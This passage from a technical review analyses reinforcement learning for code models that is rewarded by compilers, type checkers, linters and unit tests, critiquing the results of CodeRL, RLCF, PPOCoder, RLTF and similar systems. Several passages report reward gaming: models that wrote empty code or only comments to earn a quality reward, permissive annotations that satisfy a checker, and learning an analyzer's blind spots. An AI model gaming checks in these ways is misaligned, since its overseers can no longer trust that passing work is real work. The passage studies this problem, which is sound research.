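| Python | 69.2% → 90.8% | 21.6 | 58.7% → 73.4% | 14.7 |
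| C# | 63.5% → 76.7% | 13.2 | 62.8% → 76.2% | 13.4 |
| PHP | 78.4% → 85.8% | 7.5 | 65.3% → 77.9% | 12.6 |
| C | 42.7% → 48.8% | 6.1 | 66.7% → 81.2% | 14.4 |

The gains are nearly equal across target languages, between 11 and 15 points. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the large gains for Java and Python to their more lenient compilers and lack of pointers, but translations into C, which has pointers, improved about as much. They also attribute the low compile rates for C to a shortage of training data, but translations into C had the highest average compile rate after training. Those models learned from the same few program pairs as the models that translate out of C.

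The figures involving C are also very noisy because its test sets contain only 24 to 29 programs, compared with about 500 for most pairs of the larger languages. The rise from 70.81% to 95.80% for Python to C amounts to six programs. The overall scores are plain averages, although they are labelled as weighted in the caption, so these small test sets count as much as the large ones.

The table lists a 22.16% compile rate from Java to Python for a baseline that copies the source program unchanged, which casts further doubt on the measurements. This rate should be close to zero, because Java puts its code inside classes with curly braces, which Python's parser rejects. If the fault affects all models equally, the gains might still be roughly correct, but the absolute rates should be treated with some caution.

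Similarity to the reference hardly changed here either. Shojaee and colleagues measured it with CodeBLEU, which combines text overlap with matches in syntax and data flow. Average CodeBLEU by source language changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 points. This is surprising because PPOCoder's reward includes the same kinds of syntax and data-flow matches. The translation models also became more accurate on a separate benchmark with unit tests, but that improvement can't be credited to compilation alone because the reward included the reference solution.

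### What compiling is worth without training

CompCoder and PPOCoder show that models with well under a billion parameters can learn to pass a checker far more often. They do not show how many of the newly compiling programs do what the user asked. Research on repairing generated code gives some idea of how much this could matter.

*SafeTrans* (2025) uses a model to translate C programs into Rust and feeds compile errors back to it for repair, without any training. With Llama 3, compile errors fell by 47 percentage points but the share of correct translations rose by only 12, so about a quarter of the newly compiling programs were correct. With Codestral, a code model, compile errors fell by 30 points and the share of correct translations rose by 22, so nearly three quarters of the newly compiling programs were correct. Runtime and logic errors became more common in the smaller models because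 some programs that had previously failed to compile now compiled but had these other errors.

A compile reward might do better or worse than this, since training changes what the model writes. Still, the two models differ so much that a fixed ratio between compile gains and correctness gains seems implausible.

### Rust translation in 2026

It is hard to find experiments published in 2025 or 2026 that reward only compilation and report compile rates before and after training. The closest recent design is DepTrans (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), described in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*. It trains Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to translate C into Rust. Little parallel C and Rust code exists, and functions that depend on the rest of a repository often cannot be tested in isolation.

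For those functions, Feng and colleagues use the same ingredients as PPOCoder: a compiler score plus the CodeBLEU similarity to a reference translation. Functions with unit tests get their pass rate in place of CodeBLEU. The compiler score is

R_comp = 1 / (1 + N)

where N is the number of errors that the Rust compiler reports. A model that removes 39 of 40 errors now gets credit, as its score rises from 0.02 to 0.5. Most of the reward still comes at the end, because going from 40 errors to 20 adds only 0.02. The count can also mislead. An unclosed bracket can stop the compiler before it checks types, so a program with one syntax error and many hidden type errors may outscore a program that parses and has three type errors.

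The finished system compiled 60.7% of 145 repository-level test cases and translated 43.5% correctly. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, without this training but with the same procedure for supplying context and repairing errors, reached 57.2% and 41.4%. In both cases, about 72% of the translations that compiled were correct. The training let a much smaller model match a larger one, but these results don't isolate the effect of the compiler score, because the training included supervised fine-tuning on 82,500 examples as well as reinforcement learning on 2,500.

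Recent designs tend to use tests where available. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its execution reward to the share of tests passed, or −1 if none pass. A translation that doesn't compile therefore gets the same execution reward as one that compiles but fails every test.

*RLPF* (2026) trains a model to write fast code with a reward that depends on whether each program compiles, runs and passes a correctness check. Compile failures fell from 266 to 131, and correct programs rose by almost the same amount, from 34 to 167. In PPOCoder's completion results, by contrast, exact matches stayed flat. The comparison is loose because a correct program need not match a reference, but it suggests that compile gains can come with working code when the reward also covers execution and correctness.

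Current models still make compile errors on difficult tasks. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), which tested models on repository-level Rust code, an average of 65.9% of first attempts failed to compile. Letting the models see the errors and try again reduced this to 20.7%, and checking the code as the models wrote it reduced it to 13.1%. With the last method, Claude Opus 4.8 had no compile errors on one of the datasets. None of this required training, so a new compile reward for such tasks would have to do better than using the same compiler at generation time.

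### Compilation as a first gate in hardware design

Recent systems for Verilog, a language for describing circuits, generally combine compilation with a check on what the circuit does, although compile-only training might seem to suit Verilog because models have seen much less of it than Python. *VeriReason* (2025) uses feedback from testbenches, simulations that feed inputs to a circuit and check its outputs.

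In *ChipSeek* (2025), a design must compile before the training code runs its testbench. Designs that pass go through synthesis, which turns the description into a network of circuit components, and are then scored for power, speed and area. This order avoids simulating broken code. *EARL* (2025) gives zero to a design that fails its syntax check, partial credit for the right inputs and outputs, and the most credit to a design that a formal tool finds equivalent to the reference. The equivalence check is far stronger than PPOCoder's comparison with a reference, because a correct design can earn full credit even if it looks different from the reference.

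*QiMeng-CRUX* (2025) changes the reward weights during training, emphasizing compilation and correct formatting at first, then shifting toward correct function. The early emphasis on compilation fits the theoretical case for rewarding it.

Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward that uses neither tests nor a reference solution. It scores each step a coding agent takes based on changes in the errors that compilers and language servers report. (Language servers are the programs that give code editors their error messages and symbol lookups.) The reward also covers whether an edit is safe and how confidently the agent has located the code it wants to change. Zhang proves that a step that improves every component never receives a negative reward, provided that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The proof doesn't establish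 that a model trained on this reward would write better programs.

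## Experiments that reward type checks and static analysis

A type checker can reject code that parses, such as a call to a method that doesn't exist. It also reports where it found the error, which a single score for the whole program leaves out. In *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) use both the errors and their locations in a method they call RLCF, reinforcement learning from compiler feedback.

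### How RLCF scores a Java program

RLCF comes after a model's general training on code and before its fine-tuning for a particular task. Jain and colleagues used about 75,000 Java programs that solve roughly 250 problems. They hid everything after a random point in one method and had the model write the rest. All the programs were standalone, because analyzing code with outside dependencies would have slowed training too much.

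RLCF checks each sample with the standard Java 11 compiler, javac, and with ErrorProne, a plug-in that looks for common bugs in code that javac alone would accept. Another check finds variables that the program declares but never uses. If any check finds a problem, RLCF cuts the sample at the first problem and gives what remains a reward of −1.

If the sample passes, a second model, the discriminator, compares it with the reference solution. The discriminator gives a program a higher score s the more it looks like a real solution to the task, and the reward is

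R = tanh( s(sample) − s(reference) )

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A sample that scores the same as the reference gets 0, and one that scores far lower gets almost −1. Meaningless code that compiles can therefore get barely more reward than code that doesn't. In PPOCoder, by contrast, every compiling program received at least 1 before the KL penalty.

Jain and colleagues added the discriminator because a model could otherwise avoid errors by ending the program immediately. They built it on CodeBERT, a small model of code, which they first trained to treat different solutions to the same problem as similar. This should make the discriminator more tolerant of differences between solutions than PPOCoder's comparison of syntax trees. In one example, the task is to decide whether three lengths form a right triangle. A sample that read the input differently from the reference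 and swapped the sides of the equation scored about +1. Another compiled but consisted mostly of meaningless comparisons, and scored below 0.

### Where the cut puts the blame

Jain and colleagues explain the cut with the last line of this program, in which the type of `content` has no `append` method. Java's `String` is such a type:

```java
String content = "";
// code that reads a value
content.append((char) value);
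```

The compiler reports the error at `append`, so RLCF assigns the −1 there and discards everything after that word. The discarded code no longer affects the update. In the earlier Python example, `return max(xs)` lost probability because the line above it lacked a colon. Truncating the program at the missing colon would have prevented that.

The cut also brings the penalty closer to the mistake. PPO as used here measures the gap between what happened and what the value function predicted, then passes it back through the program, multiplying it by about 0.94 per token with the paper's settings. If the program ran on for another 100 tokens and the −1 came at the end, only about 0.2% of that final gap would reach the bad call, compared with all of it under the cut. A good value function could partly make up for the delay by lowering its prediction as soon as the bad call appears, but it would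 first have to learn to recognize compile errors. When Jain and colleagues trained CodeT5 without the cut, it made substantially more compile errors per program.

But the compiler doesn't always report an error where the program went wrong. A program that builds up text piece by piece should probably declare `content` as a `StringBuilder`, which does have an `append` method. In that case the mistake is in the declaration, and if the declaration comes 50 tokens before the call, only about 5% of the surprise reaches it. The update correctly discourages `append` after `String content`, but it mostly teaches the model to work around the wrong type instead of choosing the right one.

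A longer example in the paper has the same problem. The task supplies a list of values B, but the model's program reads each value into a single integer `b` and then looks one up in an array `B` that doesn't exist. RLCF cuts after `sum += B`, although the mistake is one line earlier, where the program should have stored the values in an array. The program also writes `a` for an array it had named `A`, but the model isn't trained on that error in this sample because it comes after the cut.

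When a variable is unused, RLCF penalizes its declaration, but the fault may be in a later line that should have used it.

### More Java compiles, but few more programs pass

Jain and colleagues tested three models on MBJP, a set of 966 basic Java problems with three tests each. Before testing, they fine-tuned every model on part of MBJP, either directly or after RLCF. The table gives the models' single-sample results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

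| Model | Compile rate | pass@1 | Pass rate among compiling programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350M parameters) | 60.68% → 71.82% | 4.54% → 5.08% | 7.5% → 7.1% |
| CodeT5 (770M) | 56.44% → 62.68% | 4.17% → 6.32% | 7.4% → 10.1% |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 44.42% → 53.10% | 1.88% → 2.03% | 4.2% → 3.8% |

Perfect filtering would have raised pass@1 to 5.4% for CodeGen and 2.2% for GPT-2, slightly higher than they reached with RLCF. The small drops in the last column don't necessarily mean that either model got worse at any task, as the earlier example with an easy and a hard task showed. For CodeT5, the higher compile rate accounts for only about 0.5 of the 2.2 points gained, so something else in RLCF must have helped.

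It is hard to say what caused the RLCF models' gains. The discriminator provides information about the task that the compiler does not, and the models also had extra supervised training on Java, which raised both rates even without reinforcement learning.

With RLCF, the share of compiling programs that ran without crashing fell in the single-sample results from 90.0% to 88.5% for CodeGen and from 88.6% to 84.0% for GPT-2, and hardly changed for CodeT5. The share of running programs that passed their tests rose only for CodeT5. These figures don't support Jain and colleagues' claim that in every case RLCF made compiling programs more likely to run, and running programs more likely to pass their tests.

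The results look better with more attempts. Pass@100 rose from 11.34% to 13.40% for CodeGen, from 9.27% to 16.49% for CodeT5 and from 7.21% to 10.82% for GPT-2. These percentages fit a test set of 194 problems, so the gains are 4, 14 and 7 problems. The gains are small but are good evidence that the models didn't narrow their output to a few safe programs.

The pattern was similar on a Java version of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, even though the models were not fine-tuned on it. The number of problems solved within 100 attempts, out of 161, rose from 18 to 22 for CodeGen, from 18 to 19 for CodeT5, and from 12 to 22 for GPT-2.

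Jain and colleagues also note that CodeT5 with RLCF nearly matched a CodeGen model with 2.8 billion parameters, with a pass@1 of 6.32% against 6.42%. The larger model's code still compiled more often, 72.74% of the time against 62.68%. All of these models are very weak by current standards.

### Arithmetic problems where nearly everything compiles

MathQA consists of word problems that need only simple arithmetic once the model has understood the question. Its test set had 942 problems. Almost every program the models wrote for MathQA compiled, so Jain and colleagues reported only how many passed.

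| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350M) | 18.21% → 18.82% | 23.59% → 24.34% | 28.02% → 29.93% |
| CodeT5 (770M) | 10.28% → 12.69% | 20.19% → 21.63% | 31.63% → 32.16% |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 3.26% → 7.71% | 13.36% → 19.02% | 33.01% → 34.07% |

I think Jain and colleagues go too far in taking this as a sign that compiler feedback makes a model a better programmer in general. The results show that RLCF as a whole can improve correctness without improving the compile rate, but a model can learn little from a compile reward when all its code already compiles. The supervised Java training and the discriminator seem likelier explanations, especially for GPT-2, which was originally trained on web text rather than code.

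They also cite CodeT5 on MBJP, where pass@100 rose by 7 points while the share of problems with at least one compiling program among 100 samples rose by only 1.5 points. That share was already above 91%, so it had little room to rise. With single samples, CodeT5's compile rate rose by 6 points.

### Turning changes in diagnostics into a reward

RLCF still scores a program once. Zhang's step-by-step reward, reinforcement learning from compiler and language server feedback (RLCSF), starts from the number of reported problems D, the safety of the planned edit S and the agent's confidence in its location A. S and A range from 0 to 1. The three values form a potential

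Φ = −w_D · D + w_S · S + w_A · A

where the w's are fixed, non-negative weights. The reward for a step is

r = γ · Φ(after) − Φ(before) − w_E · E

where γ discounts later rewards, and E is 1 if a tool reports an error, such as an edit that conflicts with other changes, and 0 otherwise.

In Zhang's worked example, an agent tries to rename a function. The number of problems drops from 5 to 2, the safety value rises from 0 to 1, and the confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. With γ = 1 and weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on these three changes, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924. In a second example, nothing improves and the edit conflicts, so the step gets a reward of −0.5.

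Zhang's non-negativity result follows from the formula. If D doesn't rise, S and A don't fall and no tool error occurs, every term is zero or more when γ = 1. The result can fail when γ is below 1. For example, a project with no reported problems, S = 1 and A = 0.94 has a potential of 0.494, so with γ = 0.99 a step that changes nothing gets about −0.005.

With γ = 1, the potentials in the formula cancel from one step to the next, so the total reward depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of tool errors. An agent that introduces three errors and then fixes them loses 1.5 points and gains 1.5 back, so it can't collect reward by breaking code and repairing it. RLCSF also ignores changes in D when the agent switches to checking a different part of the project, so the agent can't gain credit by moving to a cleaner file.

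The sign of the reward still doesn't reliably show whether a step was good. Deleting a function that contains five errors earns 2.5 points if nothing else refers to the function. A correct repair can also lose points, because fixing a broken import may expose type errors that the checker couldn't detect before. Zhang intends the reward to supplement a measure of task success, not to replace one. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover the tool-error penalty, so the penalty may change which policy is best.

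Zhang's paper reports no trained model, so there are no compile rates or test results to set beside RLCF's.

### Python with a type checker

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent test of a type-check reward. It uses mypy, a Python type checker that compares annotations such as `n: int` with how the program uses each value. In one example, a temperature converter declares the temperature as text and then divides it by 5, which would crash the program. Mypy reports both this error and a missing return type annotation, which has no effect on whether the code works.

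The REAL method gives a program 1 if mypy finds no problems and 0 otherwise, then averages this with the share of unit tests passed. A program that can't run gets −1. With equal weights, a correct program that lacks one annotation gets 0.5, the same as a fully annotated program that runs but fails every test.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models of three sizes with PPO on 2,038 programming problems and tested them on another 519. They also trained versions with only one part of the reward. Each cell shows the share of problems where the program passed all tests, then the share where it passed mypy.

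| Reward | 0.5B parameters | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.7% / 21.8% | 49.9% / 14.1% | 59.0% / 15.8% |
| Unit tests only | 25.0% / 17.3% | 56.1% / 14.6% | 66.7% / 15.0% |
| Mypy only | 4.4% / 99.8% | 46.6% / 93.8% | 56.5% / 94.4% |
| Both | 30.6% / 95.6% | 55.5% / 92.7% | 66.7% / 92.3% |

The type-check reward worked very well at producing code that passes the type checker. Asking the 7B model for maintainable code raised its mypy pass rate to only 23.1%. Supervised training on annotated solutions raised the rate to 86.9%, but cut the share of programs that passed their tests to 52.6%.

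After training with mypy as the only reward, all three models passed fewer tests than before. The 3B and 7B models lost about 3 points each, and the smallest lost most of its ability to solve problems. In Yao and colleagues' early experiments on a different dataset, models earned a quality-only reward by writing empty code or only comments.

The combined reward improved correctness at every size, but most of the improvement seems to come from the tests. At 7B, the tests-only model and the combined model had the same pass rate, and at 3B the tests-only model was slightly ahead. Only the 0.5B model gained from adding mypy, solving 159 problems instead of 130. Perhaps the type check gave that model something to learn from on problems where it almost never passed a test.

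The mypy-only models also depart from the filtering prediction. Before training, 68% of the 7B model's programs that passed mypy also passed their tests. Afterwards the figure was 57%, close to the 59% of all its programs that had passed tests at the start. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to add annotations to roughly the programs it would have written anyway. Adding them is good for maintainability, but it doesn't correct a wrong algorithm. (A model could also satisfy a type checker with annotations so permissive that they say nothing.)

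Yao and colleagues ran the same comparison with a security analyzer in place of mypy. For database tasks, it traces whether user input can reach a query without safeguards, which is how SQL injection attacks work. The results for the 7B model on 85 test problems show what a reward based only on tests can miss:

| Reward | Passes all tests | No vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% |
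| Unit tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% |
| Security analyzer only | 63.5% | 100% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% |

Here the static check prevented serious harm with almost no loss of correctness. The 100% figure warrants some caution because the same analyzer provided both the reward and the final score. The analyzer uses rules of thumb to recognize safe input handling, so a model trained against it may learn which unsafe code it misses.

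### Linter scores as a reward

Linters provide a finer reward than a pass-or-fail check. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used Pylint, which scores Python code from 0 to 10 and deducts points for problems ranging from undefined names to poor style. They divided this score by 10, and code that didn't parse got no credit from Pylint. They trained two diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps rather than writing from left to right.

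The training problems were so hard that a reward based on unit tests stayed near zero, even with ten samples per problem. In theory, partial credit should help most in this situation. The scores below are for one of the models, DiffuCoder, and count a problem as solved only if all three sampled programs pass.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
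| Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Code parses | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Similarity to a known solution | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking was the most reliable of the rewards that don't run code. The parsing reward scored only half as high as Pylint on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks.

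However, the 13-point advantage over unit tests on HumanEval is weak evidence for Pylint, because a reward for any extractable code did nearly as well. The gap between that reward and Pylint is about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. The extraction reward quickly rose to nearly 1 in training, so the model could learn little more from it. The 65.2% that this model scored may therefore be close to its score before training. If so, the unit-test reward made the model worse and Pylint improved it only slightly.

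The evidence for the Pylint reward is weaker on the second model, Dream-Coder. The model got its best HumanEval score with the Pylint reward, 70.9% against 69.1% with unit tests. On LiveCodeBench, however, it scored only 4.0% with the Pylint reward, compared with 7.7% with the parsing reward and 8.1% with the extraction reward.

The best reward also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. When Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder on easy problems, rewarding similarity to a known solution gave the best HumanEval result of any single reward. On medium-difficulty problems, combinations of rewards did best. Skipping the tests cut the time per training sample only from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

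In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) went beyond correctness and rewarded a set of code-quality measures. Quality improved on those measures, as expected, since the model was trained on them directly.

### OCaml, Go and TypeScript

Languages with strict compilers seem better suited to a compile reward than Python, because their compilers catch more mistakes before the program runs. Several recent projects have trained small models with such a reward, usually combined with tests. nilenso's *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that covers type checking, compilation and tests. The project trained only about 37 million added weights so that the job would fit on a single rented GPU. *Training a Golang Expert SLM with NemoRL & Ray on GKE* uses the same base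 model and rewards Go programs for compiling and passing tests. The compiler's contribution can't be determined from a single run with such a combined reward.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) uses the type system of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, without any reinforcement learning. As the model writes, the method blocks continuations that can no longer satisfy the type rules. This more than halved compile errors across a range of models and consistently increased functional correctness. The increase in correctness is also encouraging for type-based rewards, because it suggests that some programs with type errors are otherwise on the right track.

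*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) rewarded a code-repair agent only for compilation, giving it 1 if the repaired program compiled and 0 if it didn't. The compile rate rose sharply at first and then declined. The share of repairs that both compiled and were semantically correct stagnated or fell slightly, and the agent's individual edits succeeded less often. When the reward also included a signal for semantic correctness, the share of correct, compiling repairs rose steadily and the compile rate became more stable.

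## Experiments that rank compile errors below test failures

When a training problem comes with unit tests, one reward scale can cover everything from a syntax error to a correct program. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a scale that several later systems copied. The last column applies it to the four attempts at finding the largest number in a list.

| Outcome | Reward | Example |
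|---|---|---|
| Compile error | −1 | A, which lacks a colon |
| Runtime error | −0.6 | B, which calls the undefined `maximum` |
| Failed test | −0.3 | C, which returns the first number |
| All tests passed | +1 | D, which is correct |

Le and colleagues set these values by rule of thumb. A program gets −0.3 whether it fails one test or all of them. Going from a compile error to a wrong answer raises the reward by 0.7, and going from a wrong answer to a correct one raises it by 1.3.

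All the systems in this section write Python, where the −1 applies to little more than syntax errors.

### How CodeRL compares two attempts

CodeRL trains the 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, split evenly between training and testing. Each problem has about 21 unit tests. The model first trains on known solutions with a supervised loss for up to ten epochs, then on an equally weighted mixture of that loss and the graded reward.

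The graded reward doesn't enter the update directly. For each problem, the model also writes a greedy program by choosing the most probable token at every step, and CodeRL subtracts that program's reward from the reward of the sampled one. The differences are:

| Sampled program | Greedy program doesn't compile | Greedy program crashes | Greedy program is wrong | Greedy program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
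| Doesn't compile | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2 |
| Crashes | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Gives a wrong answer | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Is correct | +2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

The model solved only about 2% of the test problems after supervised training. If it did similarly badly on new samples for the training problems, the bottom row and the last column rarely applied, and most updates compared one kind of failure with another. Most of the training signal then came from the lower grades, which is when partial credit is, in theory, most likely to help.

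### A critic that predicts the kind of failure

CodeRL uses a second, smaller model, called the critic, to try to avoid penalizing the correct lines of a failed program. The critic reads the problem and a program and predicts which of the four outcomes the program will have. Le and colleagues train it on programs sampled from the supervised model, labelled with their real outcomes, and on known solutions, labelled as passing.

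To predict the outcome of a whole program, the critic pools its internal representations of all the tokens. When CodeRL trains the language model, it applies the critic's output layer to each token separately. The update then follows

(r(sample) − r(greedy)) × Σₜ qₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where qₜ is the probability that the critic gives, at token t, to the outcome that actually occurred. In program A, the wrong token is the line break that comes where a colon should be. Suppose the critic puts the chance of a compile error at 20% for the tokens before the line break and at 90% from there on. The update would then penalize the line break 4.5 times as strongly as `def`.

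CodeRL's critic would penalize `return max(xs)` just as strongly as a missing colon earlier in the program. If the critic processes tokens from left to right, as CodeT5's decoder normally does, its representation of every later token can include the missing colon. RLCF, the Java method that cuts a program at the first reported error, avoids this by discarding the later tokens. But CodeRL's critic can also penalize tokens that lead to wrong answers, which produce no error message.

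Le and colleagues report that a critic built on the smallest GPT-2 predicted the outcome of sampled programs with over 75% accuracy. That figure is for whole programs, so it doesn't measure how well the critic finds the faulty token.

### CodeRL gained ten problems in five thousand

Le and colleagues compared several ways of continuing to train the supervised model. The scores are for CodeT5 with beam search, and the last column shows them as numbers of problems solved.

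| Further training | pass@1 | Problems solved out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 100 |
| Supervised only | 1.50% | 75 |
| Graded reward only | 1.64% | 82 |
| Both, without the critic | 1.62% | 81 |
| Both, without the greedy comparison | 1.36% | 68 |
| Both, full CodeRL | 2.20% | 110 |

Full CodeRL solved 10 more problems than the model it started from. It solved 14 more interview problems, the middle level of difficulty in APPS, and 4 fewer introductory ones. With further supervised training instead, the model solved 75 problems to CodeRL's 110. This larger gap overstates CodeRL's benefit, because the supervised training had started to overfit and made the model worse, and it could have been stopped earlier.

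Without the critic, the model solved 19 fewer problems after training with the graded reward than before. The greedy comparison mattered even more because, without it, nearly every sample has a negative reward, so the update lowers the probability of almost everything the model writes, including its better attempts. Full CodeRL raised the number of problems solved by the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from 56 to 72.

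On the hardest problems, the gains for both CodeT5 and the larger GPT-J grew as Le and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem to 200. This suggests that the models' outputs stayed as varied as before, or became more so.

CodeRL's best-known score, a pass@1 of 2.69%, was achieved using both training and a later procedure called critic sampling. This procedure runs each generated program on the example tests in the problem description. It restarts generation from promising beginnings of programs that pass, and sends failing programs to a repair model along with the type of error.

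### PPOCoder keeps the scale and changes the algorithm

For APPS, Shojaee and colleagues replaced PPOCoder's ±1 compile reward with the same four values. They kept the KL penalty and the two terms for similarity to a reference solution, and trained with PPO.

| Model (770M parameters) | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 1.30% | 1.72% | not reported |
| CodeRL | 1.71% | 3.51% | 17.50% |
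| PPOCoder | 1.74% | 3.56% | 17.77% |

The difference in pass@1 between PPOCoder and CodeRL is one or two problems out of 5,000, so the two methods are effectively tied.

The gains of CodeRL and PPOCoder over CodeT5 are also hard to interpret. The CodeT5 scores match, at every difficulty level, a row in the CodeRL paper for CodeT5 before extra pretraining. Le and colleagues added ten times as much Python code and a next-token objective, which alone raised pass@1 from 1.30% to 2.00%, and started CodeRL from this improved model. Part of CodeRL's lead over CodeT5 in the table therefore came from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, and the same may be true of PPOCoder's.

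Published scores for CodeRL itself vary far more than the scores of rival methods do. Its pass@1 on APPS is 2.69% with critic sampling and 2.20% with beam search in the original paper, and 1.71% in PPOCoder's table. It is 1.30% in Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, who downloaded the public model and sampled from it at a temperature of 0.6. (A higher temperature makes sampling more random.)

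PPOCoder's lead on a second benchmark, MBPP, is doubtful for the same reason. MBPP consists of short Python problems, and neither model had trained on it. Shojaee and colleagues report a pass@80 of 68.2% for PPOCoder and 63.0% for CodeRL, and attribute the difference to the KL penalty and PPO. Liu and colleagues list CodeRL at 68.1%, which would reduce PPOCoder's lead to 0.1 percentage points.

### RLTF adds a penalty for the faulty line

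CodeRL sampled its programs before reinforcement learning began, so as the model changed, those programs no longer represented the model's current mistakes. RLTF (reinforcement learning from unit test feedback) generates new programs throughout training. One copy of the model writes programs while another learns, and a buffer holds the latest 6,400 samples.

RLTF adds three feedback terms to the supervised loss. The coarse term applies CodeRL's four grades to the whole program. The fine-grained term uses Python's error message to decide where a further penalty should fall:

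| Scope of the penalty | Errors |
|---|---|
| The reported line | Most syntax errors, undefined names, wrong types or values, bad list indexes or dictionary keys, missing imports, division by zero, reading past the end of the input, and any error not listed elsewhere |
| The whole program | Timeouts, excessive recursion, and syntax errors in programs cut off by the length limit |
| No penalty | Wrong indentation and unclosed triple quotes |

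RLTF multiplies a penalty of −0.3 by the ratio of the program's length to the length of the penalized part. If a program has 100 tokens and the faulty line has 10, each token on that line gets −3. The total is −30, the same as if RLTF had given −0.3 to each of the 100 tokens.

For program A, Python reports the missing colon on the first line. The fine-grained term penalizes that line but not `return max(xs)`, although the coarse term lowers the probability of both. The reported line isn't always the source of the mistake, since a bad list index may come from an earlier line that built the list incorrectly.

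Only the coarse term treats compile errors as the worst outcome. The fine-grained term gives a syntax error and a division by zero the same −0.3, and it doesn't penalize wrong indentation, even though that stops Python from compiling. Liu and colleagues exempt indentation errors because they have many possible causes that are hard to locate.

The third term, which Liu and colleagues call adaptive feedback, gives credit for each test passed:

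−0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests)

A program that passes 10 of 20 tests gets 0.35, but the coarse term gives it −0.3, the same score it gives a program that passes none.

For the coarse and adaptive terms, RLTF subtracts the reward of the best program the model has written so far for the same problem. If no program for a problem has compiled yet, the first one that runs but gives a wrong answer earns a positive coarse signal. Later programs with the same outcome earn zero because they only match the best reward so far. Once the model has solved the problem, neither term can be positive again, whereas GRPO would keep reinforcing wrong answers whenever the rest of the group did worse.

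### What each part of RLTF contributed

Liu and colleagues added the terms one at a time, again with the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 on the 5,000 APPS test problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30% | 4.68% | 17.80% |
| With the coarse term | 1.37% | 4.92% | 18.31% |
| With the coarse and fine-grained terms | 1.41% | 5.10% | 19.32% |
| With all three terms | 1.45% | 5.21% | 19.92% |

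The gain in pass@1 is 0.15 points, or seven or eight problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the gain is about 106 problems, which is much stronger evidence that the model learned something from the feedback. It is also evidence against the concern that a graded reward narrows the model to a few safe programs.

Liu and colleagues credit the fine-grained term with the largest improvement. It adds about twice as much as the coarse term at 1,000 attempts, but the coarse term adds more at one attempt and at ten. Leaving out only the coarse term gave a pass@1 of 1.38%.

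Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the fine-grained penalty. A penalty of zero gave 1.31%, and penalties between −0.1 and −0.5 gave 1.36% to 1.40%, so the exact size mattered little within that range. Because the result at zero is so close to the supervised model's 1.30%, this test probably left out the coarse and adaptive terms. If so, penalizing only the faulty line did about as well as combining that penalty with the four grades.

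Other training choices mattered as much as the reward. Training on a fixed set of old samples with the coarse term gave a pass@1 of 1.29%, no better than supervised training. With fresh samples, it gave 1.37%. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.2 to 1.0 lifted the full system from 1.34% to 1.45%, a bigger gain than any single feedback term brought. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, and a graded reward can only separate programs that differ.

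RLTF helped a larger model more. It raised the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen's pass@1 from 1.64% to 2.04% and its pass@1000 from 21.44% to 23.96%. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but two models that also differ in design and pretraining are weak evidence for that.

On MBPP, RLTF solved 30.4% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 25.7% for CodeRL. The evidence that RLTF outperforms PPOCoder on APPS is much weaker. Shojaee and colleagues had not released their APPS code or models, so Liu and colleagues scaled PPOCoder's published pass@1 down from 1.74% to 1.32%, in proportion to the lower score they had measured for CodeRL. RLTF's 1.45% is higher than the scaled figure but lower than the published one.

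Critic sampling improved scores far more than any of these rewards did. When Liu and colleagues applied their own version to RLTF, pass@1 rose from 1.45% to 3.27%. The higher score doesn't reflect a true single attempt, because the procedure generated five programs at each refinement or repair step.

### StepCoder starts near the end of the solution

CodeRL and RLTF are both designed to learn more from failed programs. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the four grades but instead makes success more common at the start of training, by giving the model most of a correct solution and asking it to write the rest.

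They argue that a program's difficulty grows quickly with its number of conditional statements, such as `if` tests and loops. If a solution needs three and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it gets all three right only 2.7% of the time. If it only has to write the last one, it succeeds 30% of the time and earns the +1 reward often enough to learn from it.

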